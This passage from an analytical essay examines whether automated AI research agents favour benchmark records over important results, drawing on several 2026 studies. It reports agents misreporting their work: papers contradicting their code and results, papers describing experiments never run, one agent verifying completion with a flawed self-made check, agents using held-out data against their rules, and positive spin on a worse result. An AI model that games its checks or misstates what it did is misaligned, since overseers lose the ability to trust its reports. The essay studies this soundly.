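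That last result is relevant to Koch and Peterson's argument about monoculture. They think that rewards for accuracy discouraged researchers from continuing to pursue several approaches. In these experiments, an agent judged only by its final score would have had no measurable reason to try a wider range of ideas. Variety might still help over years, when a field's main approach has stopped improving and it needs an alternative, but a search of 100 experiments is too short to show this.

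### When there is no single score to raise

Many research questions have no leaderboard. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to suggest unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and say what a good follow-up would have to achieve. In some of the 15 resulting problems, the task is to find a method that does better on a known measure. About half are exploratory, such as finding the conditions under which a theory of plasma physics stops working. For these, an AI agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question.

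Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, with no time limit and with access to the original paper, code and data. Each submission had to include a paper, the code and a record of the experiments. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the conditions on honesty and traceable evidence. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 its numbers contradicted the recorded results, and in 68 it reported work that the agent had not done.

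One example resembles scoring well on a poor test. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of its schedule. It then wrote a program that used the same incomplete schedule to check that everything had run. The program reported that all 41 experiments were complete, and the agent relied on that result in later reviews without ever noticing the missing four.

In 23 of the 135 submissions, agents also used data during development that should have been kept out of it. Clear rules in their instructions did not always prevent this.

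Missing a single condition was enough to fail, and many published papers might fail too. GPT-6 Astra met all the honesty conditions in 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol in six and Claude Opus 5.5 in four, while the other six agents never did. Four of Astra's submissions met at least 90% of the conditions for a scientific success. But the automated judge was also GPT-6 Astra, so Astra's results need more independent checking than the other agents' results.

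Lee and colleagues didn't set out to compare problems with and without a score, and their 15 problems are too varied to isolate the effect of having one. Agents also failed on the problems with a clear target. The study does show that producing something that looks like research is much easier for current agents than carrying out a scientist's plan and reporting it accurately. Some of this difficulty doesn't show up in a benchmark score, because somebody has already chosen the question, the experiment and the measure of success.

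### What is a five-hour record worth as credit?

A record has worked as credit partly because it was hard to get. A hiring committee that saw a higher score could infer that the author had a good idea, or at least did months of careful work. If five hours of machine time can produce a similar gain, the committee can infer less about the author from the score. We can still only guess how committees and reviewers will respond, but a small calculation shows what they would have reason to do.

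In the earlier invented example, where 12 of 20 important papers and 294 of 980 others set a record, a paper with a record had a 3.9% chance of being important, compared with 2% for papers in general. Suppose that automated tuning now gives a record to half of the papers that previously had none. Then 16 important papers and 637 others have one, and the chance falls to

16 / (16 + 637) ≈ 2.5%.

The papers are just as good as before, but a record is now barely useful for identifying the important ones. Authors who don't use the software would be at a disadvantage, so most would probably start using it, making records even less useful.

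A gain can still be useful after it stops earning credit. People who run FR-Spec get their text 13% faster whether a student or a machine found the bug. Even if a conference stopped treating such a gain as a reason to accept a paper, the person who maintains the code should still adopt the fix right away.

Automated tuning could even make some comparisons more informative. If a paper reports a 2% gain over its predecessor, five hours of automated work on the old method might have achieved as much without the new idea, since AutoSOTA's median gain was 2.7%. Authors could check by giving both methods the same automated search and comparing them on test data that neither search had used. If the new method still led, that would be better evidence for the idea than a record over an untuned old method. Tuning both methods would also deal with the neglected baselines that made so many recommender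 systems look better than they were.

But so far, these gains are cheap only where the experiments are small. Li and colleagues excluded papers that needed more than four GPU hours for one run, and training a leading language model takes far more. If records set with small experiments lose their value first, the records that still impress people will increasingly be ones only a large company can afford to set.

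## Would automated researchers mistake a record for an important result?

Automated research systems learn from the field's papers, and people often judge the systems by the field's standards. The inheritance claim is that if those standards favor records, the systems may come to favor records too, even when another project would matter more.

### What the claim predicts

Every possible project has an expected benchmark score and an expected importance. The inheritance claim is that a system will choose the project with the highest expected score even when another project is expected to be more important. When the same project ranks highest on both, any sensible system would choose it, so producing many records isn't evidence for the claim.

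A system can also pursue a record without mistaking it for an important result. If it was told to raise accuracy, it is following its instructions, and it might rate the result as trivial if asked. It makes a mistake only if it was told to look for important results and chooses the record anyway. New instructions would fix the first problem but not the second.

The damage depends on how closely score and importance are related. Suppose a system picks the project with the highest expected score out of 20. As in the earlier example of 20 equal methods, the best score will lie about 1.87 standard deviations above the average. If the correlation between score and importance is ρ, the chosen project's expected importance is

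ρ × 1.87 standard deviations above average.

Nobody knows how strongly benchmark scores correlate with importance. If the correlation is 0.3, a system that picks the result with the highest score would get an average importance of 0.56. That is better than picking at random, but much worse than the 1.87 it would get by choosing on importance directly.

The field's standards could reach a system through its goal, its training data, its judge, or the problems people give it.

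### When the score is the goal

AutoSOTA has the most explicit goal of this kind, because its task is to beat a published score. Scientific importance affects only the first step, in which one agent searches the paper's tables for what Li and colleagues call the "most scientifically meaningful performance number". The later steps aim only to improve that number. In the moral-values case, AutoSOTA raised a correlation without checking whether the paper's conclusions still held.

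AutoSOTA raises benchmark scores because its designers told it to, so this reveals little about the system's judgment. The same language models might behave differently with another goal.

The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI developed with university researchers, has a broader goal. It proposes ideas, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) includes the system's instructions, which describe one version as an "ambitious AI PhD student" who wants to publish a significant contribution. The system rates its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility.

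Scores still matter during the experiments. According to the paper's supplement, the system moves from tuning to its main experiments once its code beats a baseline on a metric chosen by a language model. The condition in the main text is instead that training has settled and the code runs on at least two datasets. Whichever is right, the rule didn't stop the system from writing papers about methods that failed.

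### What a model might learn from papers

Language models learn partly from research papers, whose authors usually present higher scores as advances, and may pick up that way of writing. In one paper by The AI Scientist, an error measure worsened from 0.090 to 0.093, but the paper called this a "3.3% improvement". Yamada and colleagues say the system tends to put a positive spin on negative results. But they also report that it has trouble comparing the size of two numbers, so the mistake might be unrelated to how researchers write.

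Some researchers now train models directly on how the scientific community reacts to papers. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define a paper's potential impact as the citations it can expect over its lifetime:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …,

where cₜ(p) is the number of new citations in year t. They collected about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had far more citations than the other. A model called Scientific Judge saw only titles and abstracts, and received a reward for picking the more cited paper.

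Training raised the best model's accuracy on 1,000 test pairs from 69.7% to 82.7%. The model reached 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were newer than its training pairs. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without this training. That suggests general models can already predict fairly well what gets cited, although GPT-5.4's training data may also have included information about the later success of some of these papers.

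Tong and colleagues then used the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. The Thinker writes several proposals for the same starting paper, the judge compares every pair, and each proposal's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The Thinker therefore learns to propose ideas that the judge predicts will be cited.

If citations partly reflect leaderboard position, a judge trained on them would learn to favor records. Matching papers by field and date removes the advantage of a large field or earlier publication, but not that of a fashionable topic. However, the judge could also learn to value work like the first paper on generative adversarial networks, which would not have stood out on a leaderboard.

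Researchers could cheaply test whether claiming a record sways the judge by adding "achieves state-of-the-art results" to one abstract in each test pair, or removing it, and counting how often the judge changes its choice. If it often switched to the paper with the claim, the Thinker would have an incentive to promise records in its proposals.

Other measures of taste would pass on different habits. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, test how well language models predict a paper's score on an index with seven parts. They suggest that automated research systems could use such judgments to rank ideas. The index gives these weights:

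| Part of the index | Weight (%) |
|---|---|
| Citations | 29.5 |
| Prestige of the journal | 15.3 |
| New combinations of concepts | 12.9 |
| Breadth of the references | 11.8 |
| Difference in content from earlier work | 11.6 |
| Size and international spread of the team | 10.1 |
| Break with the existing literature | 8.9 |

More than half of the score depends on who wrote the paper, where it appeared and how many people cited it. An idea that nobody has tried yet has no journal or citations. One of the benchmark's examples is a 1998 physics paper on cooling trapped atoms, which scores 46.4 out of 100 overall but only 13.8 for its team. With a perfect team score, the same paper would get 55.1 overall.

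Gao and colleagues set the index's weights by measuring how well each part predicted citations and journal prestige in 998 quantum physics papers. They then applied the same weights to medicine, finance and three other disciplines, none of which was machine learning. The index doesn't include benchmark records, so a system that used it as a target would be more likely to select for prestige than for records.

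Researchers also disagree about what is worth doing. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) reports that one scientist's taste can differ substantially from the judgment of the wider population. Its approach separates how well a proposal scores on each criterion from how much a given researcher values that criterion. If the researcher cared more about explanation, a system built this way could recognize a benchmark gain as large and still give it little weight. A model trained only on total citations has no separate weights to adjust for each researcher.

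### A judge built from conference criteria

A system that writes hundreds of papers needs a quick way to tell which are good. Yamada and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer for The AI Scientist using OpenAI's o4-mini. Given a paper's text and the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, it returns scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality, a list of strengths and weaknesses, and a decision to accept or reject. The model writes five separate reviews, then acts as area chair and combines them.

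The team validated the reviewer by comparing its decisions with ICLR's. For a human baseline, they used a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers.

| | Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
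| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Share of rejected papers it accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The ICLR papers from 2025 are the fairer test, because o4-mini could not have seen those decisions in training. On these papers, the Automated Reviewer has the same balanced accuracy as the humans but makes very different errors. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. The two columns also cover different conferences, as Yamada and colleagues acknowledge.

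This leniency matters when most papers are poor. Suppose an automated system writes 1,000 papers, of which 50 deserve acceptance. At the 2025 rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 42 of the 50 and 494 of the other 950, so only 8% of the papers it accepted would deserve it. At the human committee's rates, it would accept 24 of the 50 and about 162 of the others, and 13% would deserve it. In a separate comparison, a single instruction to reject when in doubt cut the reviewer's wrong acceptances from 45% to 18% but raised its wrong rejections from 15% to 41%.

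None of this shows whether the reviewer overvalues records. The NeurIPS form has no separate entry for records, so a model that followed the guidelines closely might give them less weight than a hurried human who turns to the results table. But Yamada and colleagues chose the model and the number of reviews by how well the decisions matched ICLR's. If ICLR's reviewers favored records, a version that also favored them would have had an advantage in that comparison.

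The Automated Reviewer also influences the system less than a training reward would. It scores finished papers, and the team used those scores to compare versions of The AI Scientist. The system could still become biased toward records if developers kept whichever version scored best, but this would take many rounds of selection.

### What happened at the workshop

Yamada and colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better". The conference's leaders and the workshop's organizers had agreed to this. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

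One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the usual bar for acceptance. The organizers said they would probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as planned for any AI-generated paper. The other two did not meet that bar. The workshop accepted about 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

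People also chose which papers to submit. For the successful paper, they picked one idea from a pool of 25, one of eight attempts at the experiments, and one of 24 drafts. They didn't edit the text. The Automated Reviewer rejected all three papers under its default instructions. After the team adjusted those instructions to workshop standards, it passed only the paper that the human reviewers liked.

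The successful paper tested whether an LSTM would get better at unfamiliar arithmetic expressions if training discouraged large changes in its internal representation from one step to the next. It claimed no record, and reported that the method didn't help and sometimes made performance worse. The other two papers examined how wrong labels affect a model's confidence and why deep learning struggles to detect crop pests.

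These topics suited a workshop on disappointing results, which was the theme the team had given the AI Scientist. The system wrote about failures when instructed to, which is some evidence against a fixed preference for records. But its behavior is equally consistent with producing whatever its venue rewards.

The team later found that about 57% of the successful paper's test examples also appeared in its training data. This overlap makes the test unreliable, because it was meant to measure how the method handles unfamiliar expressions. Neither of the two workshop reviews that the team reprinted mentions the problem, which was in the code. A human or automated reviewer that reads only the finished paper can miss a basic fault.

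### When language models agree with each other

In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) used language models instead of people to evaluate papers written by AI systems. They gave four automated systems, including both versions of The AI Scientist, 15 research proposals from a fifth system, FARS, which had already written its own papers on them. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then rated all 75 papers from 1 to 5 for originality, rigor, clarity and significance, which are close to the four criteria on the NeurIPS form.

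FARS came first, with average scores of 2.14 to 2.47 depending on the reviewer, while the other systems averaged 1.00 to 1.87. The comparison favored FARS because it had written the proposals. The two versions of The AI Scientist had a further disadvantage, because each produced three papers per proposal and a language model merged them into one.

The rankings from Gemini and Claude had a correlation of 0.907, but GPT-5.4's had a correlation of only about 0.32 with either of them. Ravideshik and Kejriwal take the first figure as validation of automated review, but it shows only that the two models agree. They would agree just as well if both had learned to reward the same superficial features. GPT-5.4 might be the worst of the three judges or the best, and only a comparison with expert ratings of the same papers could show which.

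### When only problems with a scorer get attempted

People decide which problems to give an automated system, and they can evaluate results much faster when a problem has an automatic score. A careful expert review takes days. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, a language model's review took 15 to 30 minutes per paper, and a benchmark can be quicker still. A developer who wants to compare 100 versions of a system will naturally choose tasks that a program can score.

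*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 well-known projects on automated AI research. Twelve rely on automatic scoring, including one graded by a language model, and three rely on human reviewers. The list is a selection, so the exact proportion means little, but it is plausible that the field leans toward automatic scoring. The need for automatic scoring also affects training. Tong and colleagues point out that a popular form of reinforcement learning needs answers a program can check, which makes it hard to use for proposing research ideas.

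An automated researcher with perfect judgment would still produce mostly records if every problem it received came with a leaderboard. Any mistake would then be made by the people choosing the problems. How much it would matter depends on how much important work can be done by raising a well-chosen score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how far progress at the leading AI companies depends on such work and how far it depends on open-ended research.

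### Two questions without a leaderboard

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central, open-ended questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The first question was whether researchers can break a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The second was how to build a detector that warns users when a model for tabular data has become less accurate because new data differ from the old. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the language model, and additional GPUs.

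The agents reviewed the literature, fixed problems with rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Human help was limited to matters such as a software bug, a 24-hour extension and a request to make the writing clearer. But the authors rejected both papers, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6.

David Africa, reviewing the persona paper, objected that the agent had picked its five traits without a principled reason. The agent measured each trait partly by counting words typical of it, after training the model on text full of those words. Africa also couldn't see what the method was good for, since an existing technique did as well under equal conditions. Viet Nguyen, reviewing the detector paper, rejected its main conclusion that no internal signal could work, because the agent had tried only a few.

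The detector paper had something like a record, since its method beat two established detectors on artificial data. Nguyen called this the only respectable result, but it wasn't enough to make the paper good. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and only 0.60 on real ones. The agent had also written its own version of one of the established detectors, although the original code was public, so the comparison may have been unfair. And Nguyen thought the method was essentially one that other researchers had already published.

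This looks like the field's habit of beating a doubtful baseline, but the agents behaved differently overall. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Both agents started with ambitious positive claims, dropped them when experiments failed, and ended with negative results. An agent seeking a record would have had reason to keep looking for a test it could win.

The agents' failures were mostly errors of judgment. They abandoned their best ideas after small, weak experiments and finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. Their own automated reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the authors later made, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats. A more lenient outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

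Two cases can't show how often agents would fail. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers, and were coauthors of the study. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw similar failures, but that model and the original one are both older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

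The study is therefore stronger evidence that agents struggle to recognize important results than that they mistake records for important results. An agent with poor judgment may still come to rely on scores, because a score is a definite target.

### How people could prevent the mistake

Developers can easily give the system a different goal when they want something measurable, such as lower energy use or a method that works on five new datasets. They could also ask for a prediction about how a model behaves and an experiment to test it, as Diaz-Rodriguez recommends. "Do something important" is a harder goal to set, because somebody has to decide whether the system succeeded. If developers judge that by citations or an automated reviewer, they bring back the field's existing standards. Changing the goal works only to the extent that someone can specify importance, or at least recognize it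 reliably.

An agent also doesn't need publications to graduate or build a career, so it has less reason than a PhD student to prefer small, safe gains. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues gave up attractive claims with no apparent reluctance. But agents' developers do have careers and customers, and may prefer a system whose successes can be shown on a chart. Without the need to publish, a system has one less reason to chase records, and no one has to define importance to achieve this, but that leaves open what the system should pursue instead.

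Cheap automated labor could make existing records more trustworthy. Agents could rerun old baselines with proper tuning, run ablations, and test methods on new data. The AI Scientist already has a stage for ablations and can repeat an experiment with different random seeds. An early version produced complete papers for about $10 to $15 each. This remedy is the easiest to specify because testing whether a gain survives equal tuning doesn't require a definition of importance, though a gain that survives may still be unimportant. People would also have to check the agents' work, since The AI Scientist let training examples into its test set.

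Li and colleagues hope that people will keep the conceptual questions and leave the repetitive experiments to machines. A good scientist can often recognize a promising question without being able to write down a rule for it, so this arrangement doesn't require a formal definition of importance. It does require people who can judge importance, who don't choose problems mainly for their leaderboards, and who stay involved after choosing them. The researchers who worked with Kirgis and colleagues had chosen the questions, but the detector agent gave up on building the kind of detector they wanted and argued that it was impossible.

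### A test with conflicting projects

A direct test would have systems choose between two projects, one with a higher expected score and one that experts later use more. In the invented street-sign example, project A changes one setting in the leading method and will probably gain 0.3 points on the Signs benchmark. Project B investigates why all existing methods fail at dusk, and won't set a record. Three years later, nobody uses A's setting, but many groups use B's explanation to build better cameras.

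Researchers would need a few hundred such pairs, described using only information available at the start. To measure later use, they could ask experts which results had changed their own work, without showing them the benchmark scores. Citation counts would be a poor substitute because they may partly reflect the records themselves.

The test could also separate the four routes:

| Route | What the testers change | Evidence for the route |
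|---|---|---|
| Goal | They ask for a record, or for the project experts will find most useful. | The system picks A only when they ask for a record. |
| Training data | They compare a model before and after training on citations, and ask both for usefulness. | The trained model picks A more often. |
| Judge | They show the system an automated reviewer's ratings of the proposals, or leave them out. | The ratings move its choices toward A. |
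| Available problems | They let the system choose from all the projects, or only from those with an automatic scorer. | It picks B from the full list, but the shorter list contains only projects like A. |

In some pairs, the same project should be ahead on both score and usefulness. A system that can't pick the better project in those pairs probably lacks the knowledge to judge either, and its choices on the conflicting pairs would mean little. Testers should also ask the system to rate the importance of both projects. If it chose one project for a record but rated the other as more important, it would be following instructions rather than mistaking a record for an important result.

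Human researchers should take the same test. Suppose that, when asked which is more useful, they pick A in 60% of 200 conflicting pairs and a system picks A in 45%. The system would still make many mistakes, but it would favor records less than the people whose papers it learned from. The standard error of each percentage is about 3.5 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain a 15-point gap.

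Waiting to learn which projects experts use is the slow part of the test. Famous old examples won't work, because a model may already know how they turned out. Testers could instead use a model whose training data stop in 2023 and give it projects from 2024, which would already have had two years to prove useful. They could also record which new proposals today's systems choose and check those choices in 2029.
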